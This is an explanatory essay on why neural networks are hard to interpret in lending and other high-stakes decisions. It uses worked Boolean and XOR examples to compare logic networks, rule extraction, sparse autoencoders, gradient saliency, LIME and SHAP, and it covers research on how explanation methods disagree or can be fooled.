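# Why neural networks are hard to interpret where fairness, safety and the law are at stake, and whether built-in logical structure helps

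## What would it mean to know which features drove a prediction?

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns its inputs into a prediction. It became a separate subject as learned models spread into lending, medicine, hiring and criminal justice, where a bad prediction can deprive someone of a loan, a treatment or their liberty, and where that person or a regulator may want to know the reason for it. Neural networks get most of the attention because they often predict well and it is hard to see how. The term has no agreed technical definition. Lipton (2016) reviewed the literature in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* and concluded that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas, and that researchers often call a model interpretable without saying which one they mean.

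Two claims recur in this literature. The first is that people must know which features drove a model's prediction if the model is to be fair, safe and lawful, and the second is that a network built from logical operations can supply this knowledge without losing accuracy. On the first, Carrow, Erwin and colleagues (2025) write in *Neural Reasoning Networks* that for many tasks such an understanding "is necessary to ensure fairness, safety, and legal compliance". Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, call it crucial for equitable models. Financial supervisors take a similar view with more reservations. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) treat explainability as essential for accountability and regulatory compliance, but would let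 banks use some poorly explainable models where these perform better and safeguards are in place.

Both claims depend on the phrase "which features drove the prediction", and that phrase has more than one meaning, as a very small example shows.

### A lending rule and a neuron

A feature is one input that a model receives about a case, such as income or blood pressure. Researchers who study the insides of networks also use the word for any meaningful piece of information that a network encodes in its internal activity, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out, but the features that lenders and doctors ask about are the inputs. To train a model, a developer collects past cases with known outcomes, such as old loans and whether each borrower repaid. A procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit those outcomes. For neural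 networks, the usual procedure is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Prediction means running the trained model on a new case.

Imagine a lender that looks at three yes/no features. L is 1 if the applicant made a late payment in the past year. D is 1 if the applicant's debt exceeds 40% of income. S is 1 if the applicant has savings worth three months' expenses. The lender's rule is:

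refuse if (L or D) and not S.

The three connecting words are the basic operations of Boolean logic, the arithmetic of true (1) and false (0). OR gives 1 when either or both of its inputs are 1. AND gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. NOT swaps 1 and 0.

| L | D | S | L or D | not S | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | lend |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse |
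| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse |
| either | either | 1 | either | 0 | lend |

One applicant has a late payment, high debt and no savings: L=1, D=1, S=0. The lender refuses.

A neural network can reach the same decisions by arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a nonlinear step. The simplest such step outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can reproduce the whole table with weights of 1 for L, 1 for D and −2 for S, and a constant of −0.5, which make the total L + D − 2S − 0.5. For the refused applicant, the total is 1.5, so the neuron outputs 1, meaning "refuse". If the same person had savings, the total would be −0.5 and the neuron would output 0, meaning "lend".

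Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* that McCulloch and Pitts justified the original artificial neuron, in 1943, by its ability to model networks of ANDs and ORs. Practical networks stack many neurons in layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Without the nonlinear step, the stack would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. A smooth version of that step also gives gradient descent a slope to follow. The ordinary multilayer networks that Carrow and colleagues trained on 22 datasets had about 62,000 adjustable numbers on average, compared with four in the neuron above.

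A network of that size is what people usually mean by a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term both for a function too complicated for any human to understand and for one that its owner keeps secret. In the second sense, even the small lending rule would be a black box if the lender refused to disclose it.

### Four questions in one phrase

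Ask which features drove the refusal, and there are at least four things the question could mean.

The question could be about which features the model uses at all. A feature counts as used if changing it would alter the decision for some possible applicant. The table shows that all three features meet this test. But the test describes the rule as a whole, and a feature the rule uses may make no difference in a particular case. Suppose D marked a protected trait, such as belonging to a minority, instead of high debt. The rule would then discriminate, since among people with neither late payments nor savings it refuses those with D=1 and accepts those with D=0. The refused applicant, however, would still have been refused with D=0 because of the late payment.

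Logicians can make this distinction using sufficient reasons. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) defines a sufficient reason as, in effect, a minimal set of facts about the case that guarantees the decision whatever the remaining features are. A decision always has at least one and can have a very large number. This refusal has two, "late payment, no savings" and "high debt, no savings". *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) applies the idea to bias. If every sufficient reason for a decision contains a protected feature, the decision is biased. If only some do, the decision is not biased but the classifier is, because it will make a biased decision about somebody else. In the paper's admissions example, the decision on Scott is biased because all four of its sufficient reasons contain a protected feature. The decision to admit Robin is not biased, but three of its five sufficient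 reasons contain a protected feature, which shows that the classifier is.

The question could also be how much each feature contributed in this case. Answering with numbers requires someone to compare the applicant with. If that person has a clean record, low debt and savings, Shapley values, which come from a game theory formula for dividing credit among players, give S two thirds of the refusal and L and D a sixth each. If that person has a clean record and low debt but no savings, S gets nothing and L and D get half each. Only the comparison has changed, and I see no fact about the rule that makes either comparison the right one. The choice depends on what the person asking wants to know.

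On a third reading, it means knowing what change would have produced a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, call this a counterfactual explanation. In their example, a lender tells someone that an income of £45,000, instead of £30,000, would have secured the loan. For the refused applicant, savings alone would have been enough. Without savings, the applicant would have needed both a clean payment record and lower debt, because either a late payment or high debt is enough to trigger the rule. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) analyses a decision of this form. Its necessary reasons, translated to the loan, are "no savings" and "late payment or high debt", and making either one false can overturn the refusal.

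Which of these routes is the smaller change depends on how we measure it. The savings route changes fewer features, but putting aside three months' expenses may take years, while the late payment will drop out of the one-year window by itself. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) argues more generally that there is no meaningful way to convert between the scales of different features, so someone has to choose a measure of distance. A short counterfactual also leaves out relevant features. "You would have got the loan with more savings" is true, but it mentions neither the late payment nor the debt, and without those two the savings would not have mattered. *FLEX* (2025) warns that counterfactuals alone do not show which features are most important, and that a feature critical in one subgroup may be irrelevant in another. In this example,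 L and D are irrelevant among applicants with savings.

Finally, someone may be asking which features cause the outcome in the world, which here is failure to repay. Late payments may predict it only because losing a job tends to cause both. In that case L is informative, but erasing a late payment from the record would not make anyone more likely to repay. Inspecting the rule shows what it uses and what would reverse its decision, but not what causes failure to repay. Wachter and colleagues say explicitly that a counterfactual describes what a decision depends on and need not reflect any causal relationship. They mention someone who trusts people for being Capricorns. A lender with that belief could accurately tell a rejected applicant that a different birthday would have changed the decision, even though birthdays don't affect repayment.

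Lipton retells the case of a model trained to predict death from pneumonia, which assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, because they had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given patients with asthma lower priority for the treatment that had reduced their risk.

So a demand for "the features that drove" a prediction needs clarifying, and official definitions do not settle what it means. Among the definitions that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collect, the US regulators' concerns how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD's concerns whether the people affected can understand how an outcome came about. None of them requires identifying causes in the world. A full printout of a model's formula might satisfy the US definition without helping a refused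 applicant understand the decision.

### Explaining a model or reading it

People can explain a model's predictions in two broad ways. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. Often it is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in the prediction. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by construction, meaning that people can read the model's own computation without a second model to explain it.

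Rudin argues for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions, rather than explaining opaque ones afterward. She reasons that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. In particular, it can be wrong about which features the original used. Her example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in her datasets, so a second model could imitate the predictions fairly well using race. The resulting explanation could be that someone is "predicted to be arrested because they are black", even though the original model never received race as an input.

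Reading the model itself avoids that error, but only if people can in fact read it. Lipton separates three senses in which a model might be transparent:

- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will converge to a unique solution.

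The lending rule does well on simulatability, because a clerk could apply it in seconds, and on decomposability, because every part of it translates into plain English. Its algorithmic transparency depends on how the lender arrived at it, which the rule alone doesn't show. A list of five thousand such rules would still be decomposable, because each rule would have a meaning, but it wouldn't be simulatable, because no clerk could work through them all. Lipton therefore denies that rule-based systems are intrinsically interpretable, since an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree (a flowchart of yes/no tests) may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) classes decision trees as simulatable, but its experiments capped their depth at six tests, since deeper trees would typically have hundreds or thousands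 of nodes.

Even in a decomposable model, a part that looks meaningful by itself can depend for its meaning on what else is in the model. Lipton notes that in a model that predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

### Without losing accuracy

The claim for logical structure is also about accuracy, and plain accuracy is a poor measure when one outcome is rare. If 95 of 100 borrowers repay, a model that approves everyone is right 95% of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the share of each class that the model predicts correctly. This model is right about all the repayers and none of the defaulters, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher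 risk score than a randomly chosen repayer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

In *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks*, Yue and Jha (2024) trained networks whose neurons each perform a logical operation on two inputs. They reported balanced accuracy comparable to or better than that of ordinary neural networks across twenty classification tasks. Carrow and colleagues used a different logical design and found AUC statistically similar to that of random forests and XGBoost, two strong methods that combine many decision trees. But Suh and Jha (2026), from the same laboratory as Yue and Jha, acknowledge in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* that logic networks trail conventional ones on several datasets and that making them bigger does not reliably close the gap.

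Rudin argues that on tables of meaningful features, simple models such as logistic regression or short decision lists often do about as well as neural networks once someone has prepared the data properly. If so, researchers who show that a logic network matches a neural network's accuracy on such data still have to show that it is easier to read than the simple models already available.

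## Why do a neural network's weights not show which features matter?

Anyone could see from the weights of the single neuron that reproduced the lending rule that savings pushed towards lending, strongly enough to cancel both a late payment and high debt. The weights were readable because each input reached the output by exactly one route. In a network with layers, an input reaches the output through many units at once, and the nonlinear step in each unit can open or close the route through it depending on the other inputs.

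### Features that matter only in combination

Suppose a bank screens card purchases using two yes/no features. A is 1 if a foreign bank issued the card, and B is 1 if the goods are going to a foreign address. The bank wants to flag a purchase when exactly one of these is 1, a pattern called XOR, or "exclusive or". If the four combinations are equally common, the bank should flag half of the purchases on foreign cards and half of those on domestic cards. Knowing only A therefore doesn't help predict whether a purchase should be flagged, and the same is true of B, but knowing both is enough to decide correctly every time.

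No single weighted sum can do this. *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks*, a programming exercise, fits a weighted sum to the four cases by least squares. The best fit gives both inputs a weight of 0 and outputs 0.5 in every case, so someone reading those weights would conclude that neither feature matters.

Two hidden units (units between the inputs and the output) are enough to solve the problem if they use ReLU, a nonlinear step that keeps a positive total as it is and replaces a negative one with 0. Ma (2025), in *Goodfellow Deep Learning*, a recap of a standard textbook, presents XOR as the example of what ReLU adds to a linear model. One solution is:

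h₁ = ReLU(A + B)

h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network contains two different weighted sums, and B determines which of them applies to A. While h₂ is 0, the output is A + B, so a foreign card raises it by 1. Once both hidden units are above zero, the output is 2 − A − B, so a foreign card lowers it by 1. A's weights don't show this clearly. Both are 1, which suggests that A always raises the output, as it does in the first sum. But following A's routes to the output gives 1 × 1 through h₁ and 1 × (−2) through h₂, a total of −1, which suggests that A lowers the output and is correct only for the second sum.

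A different set of weights gives the same four answers: h₁ = ReLU(A − B), h₂ = ReLU(B − A), and output = h₁ + h₂. But A's routes now total 0 instead of −1.

Each ReLU unit can be on or off, and each pattern of on and off units has its own weighted sum of the inputs. With two hidden units, there are at most four patterns, and a person can work through them by hand. With a hundred, there are 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, and although most may never occur, nobody can tell which do by glancing at the weights.

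### Features spread across units

One might hope that each hidden unit at least stands for something. Often it doesn't. In a distributed representation, one unit serves several features and one feature is spread over several units. Here is a small case with the lending features L (late payment) and D (high debt):

h₁ = ReLU(L + D)

h₂ = ReLU(L − D + 1)

score = ½h₁ + ½h₂ − ½

Both units respond to debt, but its effects cancel out, so the score equals L in all four cases. Someone inspecting either unit would wrongly report that the network uses debt. No unit responds only to late payment, the one feature that affects the score.

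In the early 1990s, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik tried starting with units that had meanings. Their 1994 paper, *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, describes how to write an expert's rules into a network before training it. Every fact in the rules gets an input unit, every intermediate conclusion gets a hidden unit, and large weights connect the units that the rules connect. At this stage the network gives the same answers as the rules. The procedure then adds extra links with weights near zero, so the network can learn what the rules missed, and trains the whole network on examples.

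The 1994 paper left extraction aside, but Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, had already reported getting knowledge back out of trained networks on two problems from molecular biology. One was recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene, and the other was recognising splice junctions, the boundaries of the superfluous DNA that cells cut out when they make proteins. Perreault and colleagues therefore overstate the difficulty when they write that nobody could get the knowledge back out after training because of its distributed representation.

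The obvious way to extract rules is to list, for each unit, every set of inputs whose weights add up to more than the unit's threshold. The number of possible sets doubles with each extra input, and even a restricted search produced more than 300 rules per problem. Towell and Shavlik's method first groups links with similar weights. In their example, a unit has three links of weight 6.1 and four of weight 1.1. One strong link plus all four weak ones adds up to 10.5, below the threshold, while two strong links add up to 12.2, above it. The weak links therefore never change the result, and the unit can be replaced by the rule "at least two of the three strong links are active".

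The extracted rules gave the same answer as the network on 93% of the splice-junction training examples and 99% of the promoter ones. On new examples, they were about as accurate as the networks or slightly better. But where the network was wrong, the rules agreed with it only 31% of the time on splice junctions and 10% on promoters. The rules are therefore good replacements for the network but explain its mistakes poorly, which is a serious weakness when someone the network has wrongly refused asks why.

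The method also needs units that keep their original meanings through training. Towell and Shavlik found that units usually did, but most networks start from random weights, so their units have no original meanings. Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, faced this problem when they added hidden units with no assigned meaning to the splice-junction network. They had to name each new unit after the stretch of DNA it took as input. The signs were also arbitrary, since a unit could learn to signal the absence of a pattern as easily as its presence, and the raw rules were full of double negatives until the researchers flipped the signs. The final rules were short, and most of their conditions reappeared when the researchers retrained the network on slightly different data. It helped that they had connected each new unit to a short stretch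 of DNA and to only one output.

Logical units do not guarantee that a network will be easy to interpret. Perreault and colleagues trained networks to recognise a win for X at tic-tac-toe, and their own design recovered the exact rules. An earlier design, which also had AND and OR units but combined them in a final weighted sum, spread the rules across those units.

### Near-copies of a feature

Imagine that a lender records each applicant's income twice, once from the application form and once from tax records, in thousands of pounds. For nearly everyone the two figures match. Consider four ways of weighting them:

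| Weight on stated income | Weight on taxed income | Score if both are 40 | Score if stated is 40, taxed is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 1 | 80 | 70 |
| 0 | 2 | 80 | 60 |
| 5 | −3 | 80 | 110 |

As long as the figures match, the data fit every row equally well, though in the last row taxed income appears to count against the applicant. With exact copies, plain gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the gap between their random starting values remains after training. Developers often add a penalty for large weights, but the choice of penalty then helps determine the weights. A penalty on squared weights favours the even split, while a penalty on absolute weights rules out 5 and −3 but is the same for the other three rows.

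Removing a feature and retraining doesn't reliably show whether it matters either. The lender could drop either column without losing accuracy, so each might look unimportant, even though dropping both could ruin the model. The models that keep different columns differ only on unusual applicants, such as someone whose tax record lags behind a new job. Researchers use the term Rashomon set for all the models that fit the same data about equally well, and including near-copies of a feature is one easy way to make that set large.

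Accidental correlations cause similar trouble. Towell and Shavlik found networks that got every training example right but failed on other cases, using artificial problems where the correct rule was known. They attributed these errors to spurious correlations among links with small weights. Their extraction method dropped those links and, in all but one comparison, needed fewer examples than the network to get every case right.

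### Many mechanisms for one behaviour

The two XOR networks above also differ in their logic. The one in the table amounts to "at least one is foreign, but not both", and the other to "foreign card and home delivery, or home card and foreign delivery". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks into understandable algorithms, often assume that only one such description is true of a given trained network.

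Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested the expectation on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR perfectly. They found 85 circuits in it, meaning parts of the network that still get every answer right with the rest removed. On average, each circuit's units could be read as logic gates in 535.8 different ways that were consistent with their activity, or about 45,500 ways across all the circuits.

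They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for where the network might implement it. To test a location, they copied the activity of the chosen units from a run on one input into a run on another, then checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. The two algorithms they tried on the main example both passed perfectly, in 159 different placements. For another XOR network, in the appendix, they listed 56 candidate formulas, of which four had valid placements.

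These counts include some near-duplicates. In the appendix, two of the readings differ only in the final gate, and the two gates give different outputs only for a combination of values that never occurs. Still, as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the readings to one.

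Something similar happens in real language models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, showed that removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a *Lion King* riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) built comparable riddles for three smaller models, chose 12 influential neurons for each riddle, and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. Overwriting all 12 made the model favour the alternative answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, two subsets with no neuron in common each had this effect alone.

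Having several valid readings hardly matters for finding out which inputs affect the output. Every valid reading of the XOR network reproduces the same table, so all give the same result when A or B changes. It matters more to someone who wants to know what the network computes along the way, for instance whether it infers an applicant's sex before producing a decision. Méloux and colleagues raise the pragmatic reply that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it, even if other explanations do too.

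### What reverse-engineering can recover

Researchers who study the internal workings of networks explain distributed representation with the superposition hypothesis, the hypothesis that a network can store more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of the units' activity. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes how this leads to sparse autoencoders, which are meant to find those directions.

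Suppose two units store the three lending features in directions 120 degrees apart, with L as (1, 0), D as (−0.5, 0.87) and S as (−0.5, −0.87). If only L is present, the activity is (1, 0). Multiplying this by each direction, number by number, and adding the results gives 1 for L and −0.5 for each of the others. A ReLU step then sets the negative values to zero, leaving only L. If L and D are both present, each is recovered at half strength. If all three are present, the activity cancels to zero, the same as if none were. Storing features this way therefore works well only when few are present at a time.

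A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from data. It is a second network that usually spreads the activity over a larger number of units and then rebuilds the original from them. Its training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises having many units active at once. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, apply the idea to tables of features:

1. They train an ordinary network on the table.
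2. They train a sparse autoencoder on the activity of its last hidden layer. For a credit dataset with 1,000 cases, this turned 19 units into 57.
3. They retrain the output weights on the rebuilt activity and merge the final layers, so that the prediction depends on a weighted sum of the autoencoder's units.
4. For each unit, they collect the training cases that activate it strongly and search for a short rule that picks out only such cases.

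They report accuracy comparable to that of black boxes, and the rules are short, averaging between two and three conditions. On census data, one unit's rule is "not married, education level below 13, capital gain at most 8,028", which covers 76% of the people who strongly activate the unit. Another unit's rule describes women aged 18 or younger who work less than 25 hours a week, but it covers only 24% of that unit's cases. An auditor would want to know that a rule mentions gender, and also what the cases it doesn't cover have in common.

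The method recovers an exact final sum, but its labels are approximate. The sum uses each unit's activity, which the original hidden layers still compute, rather than the unit's rule. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are post hoc and that some units get no rule, although those units still count towards predictions. The explanations can also be long. The average decision involved about 3 active units for spam detection, 19 for credit and 115 for predicting forest cover.

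The wider evidence on sparse autoencoders, most of it from language models, gives further reasons for caution. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in their review of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, distinguish whether a unit has a meaningful label from whether the original network uses it in its computation. They cite experiments in which autoencoders scored about as well on randomised networks as on trained ones, so a good interpretability score need not reflect anything the network learned. They also describe cases in which a concept splits across several units, or a specialised unit activates in place of a broader one on some inputs. An inactive "female" unit would therefore not prove that the network had no information about the applicant's sex.

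## Can explanations computed after training fill the gap?

Most post-hoc explanations treat the network as a function from inputs to a score and measure how the score responds to different inputs, without interpreting the individual weights. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) describes such methods, which explain one prediction at a time, as currently the most prominent way to obtain an explanation. Three of the best known, gradient saliency, LIME and SHAP, are simple enough to try on the refused applicant, who had a late payment, high debt and no savings.

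### Gradient saliency

Training uses gradients to calculate how the error changes with each weight. Gradient saliency keeps the weights fixed and calculates how fast the output changes with each input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used these gradients to make saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the score for a given class.

The neuron that reproduced the lending rule jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no useful slope. Suppose the lender replaces the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), where t is the neuron's total, L + D − 2S − 0.5. The refused applicant's total is 1.5, which gives a refusal score of 0.82. The gradient is about 0.15 for L, 0.15 for D and −0.30 for S. The score is therefore most sensitive to savings, which lower it.

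These gradients depend on how sharp the curve is. If the lender multiplies every weight and the constant by ten, all the decisions stay the same, but the applicant's score is so close to 1 that all three gradients fall below 0.00001. Researchers call this saturation. One response is to multiply each gradient by the input's value, which gives L and D 0.15 each but S exactly 0, because the applicant has no savings. Another is integrated gradients, which averages each input's gradient along a straight path from a chosen baseline to the case, then multiplies that average by the change in the input.

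### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Create variations of the case by changing some of its features.
2. Run the black box on each variation.
3. Give each variation a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
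4. Fit a weighted sum of a few features to the black box's outputs, so that errors on nearby variations cost more.
5. Report the coefficients of that sum as the explanation.

With three yes/no features there are only eight possible cases, so LIME can use them all. If all eight count equally, the coefficients are 0.25 for L, 0.25 for D and −0.75 for S. If each changed feature divides a case's weight by four, the coefficients become 0.16, 0.16 and −0.96. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the coefficients for L and D approach zero, because savings are the only feature that would reverse this applicant's refusal if changed alone. LIME also limits the number of features it reports, so with a limit of one, this applicant would hear only about savings.

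### SHAP and the reference person

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the difference between a prediction and some reference prediction among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value from game theory:

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set T of features that leaves out feature i. The term v(T) is the model's output when the features in T have the applicant's values and the rest are missing. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to T, and the first is the weight on that change. The weights assume that features are added one at a time, with every order equally likely.

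A model can't usually run with features missing, so something has to replace them. The simplest replacement is the values of a reference person. Start from that person, switch the features to the applicant's values one by one, and note which switch turns approval into refusal:

| Order of switching | Reference has savings (L=0, D=0, S=1) | Reference has none (L=0, D=0, S=0) |
|---|---|---|
| L, D, S | S | L |
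| L, S, D | S | L |
| D, L, S | S | D |
| D, S, L | S | D |
| S, L, D | L | L |
| S, D, L | D | D |

When the reference person has savings, S makes the difference in four of the six orders, and L and D in one each, so their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The formula also gives S a share of 2/3, because S makes no difference when it joins first and a difference of 1 when it joins L alone (weight 1/6), D alone (weight 1/6) or both (weight 1/3). When the reference person has no savings, L and D get 1/2 each and S gets 0.

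In practice, SHAP usually averages over a reference group, often drawn from the training data, so the result still depends on who is in the group. If half of the group resembles the first reference person and half the second, every feature gets a third. If more of the lender's other customers start saving, the share for savings goes up, even though the rule and the applicant have not changed. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tables of features rarely have a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attribution.

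Lundberg and Lee argued for Shapley values on the grounds that they are the only additive attributions with three desirable properties. The shares add up to the prediction, missing features get nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also showed how to choose LIME's weights so that its regression returns Shapley values. But as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the proof takes v as given, and v depends on the reference.

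*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares several ways of defining the Shapley value for a model's features and finds that their results differ so much that the uniqueness proof loses its meaning. Some versions credit features that the model never uses. Suppose a lender's model uses stated income but not taxed income, and the two always match. One version of SHAP fills in missing features with the values expected from the known ones. Knowing taxed income is then as good as knowing stated income, so the two share the credit equally.

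### Do the explanations depend on the model?

An edge detector can outline the object in a picture without using a trained model, so a convincing outline in a saliency map doesn't show that the map explains the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore tested whether the maps change when what the network has learned changes, as they must if they explain it. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

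Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, a method that works from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had random weights, so someone judging by eye would have missed that the signs of the attributions had become unrelated to the originals.

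*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the task, which makes the earlier result on guided backpropagation less clear. Its modified test used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. Someone who wants to rely on a method therefore has to test it on a task like their own.

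### Why do methods disagree?

The calculations for the refused applicant give conflicting results. A positive number below means that the applicant's value for a feature, or more of that feature, pushes towards refusal. For gradients and LIME, the minus sign means that having savings pushes towards approval.

| Method | Late payment | High debt | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.30 |
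| Gradient × input | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Shapley, reference has savings | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Shapley, reference has none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Depending on the method, savings are either the most important feature or irrelevant. Every row is calculated correctly, so the results differ because the methods measure different things.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about how often this happens in their work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees cared about which features came top, in what order and with which sign, but didn't expect the numbers to match. Krishna, Han and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement.

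They then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset covered 4,937 criminal defendants, described by seven features and labelled by COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Gradients agreed closely with gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, but disagreed strongly with gradients multiplied by the input, as in the table above. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where two methods usually gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed well when they scored whole patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a rank correlation of only 0.001.

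When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of the responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or showed that the practitioner didn't know. Practitioners chose KernelSHAP, a common implementation of SHAP, in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. If practitioners settle conflicts by a method's reputation, a lender could change the official reason for a refusal by changing its explanation software.

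*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with the amount of agreement adjustable. This may make models easier to explain consistently, but the explanation the methods agree on may still not be the one the applicant needed.

### Can a biased model get an innocent explanation?

A lender with something to hide could build a model that misleads these explanation methods. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided real cases purely by race or gender, and showed that both methods could give them harmless-looking explanations. LIME and SHAP rely on artificial variations of a case, which often look unlike real people, so a model can behave differently on them than it does on applicants.

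On the COMPAS data, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first, in place of race, for every defendant the researchers tested. For one defendant, the coefficient on race went from −0.42 to 0. SHAP was harder to fool. It ranked the irrelevant feature first for 84% of defendants, and the disguised model matched the undisguised racist model on only 91% of real cases, against 100% for the model built to fool LIME. Models designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those designed to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME, so using both methods offers some protection but no guarantee. If the company under investigation gives a regulator an explanation that shows no use of race, the regulator has learned little about whether the model uses it.

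### What can a feature's score reveal about the model?

Even when the lender is honest and the reference is well chosen, a feature's score may not support the conclusions people draw from it. One example is the bank that flags a card purchase when either the card or the delivery address is foreign, but not both. If both are foreign, the reference could be a purchase where neither is. The bank doesn't flag either purchase, so the Shapley values must add up to zero. By symmetry, each feature gets zero, even though changing either one alone would make the bank flag the purchase.

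*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general among methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the reference data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

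Suppose a risk score depends only on income. Completeness then requires the attribution for income to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If these scores are 0.7 and 0.4, the attribution is 0.3 whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the applicant's score.

The theorem extends this to many features. It applies to someone who sees only the attribution and must decide which of any two behaviours the model has near a case, such as the score rising or falling with income. Over all the models the theorem allows, their worst-case chances of recognising each behaviour add up to at most 1, a total they could reach by tossing a coin.

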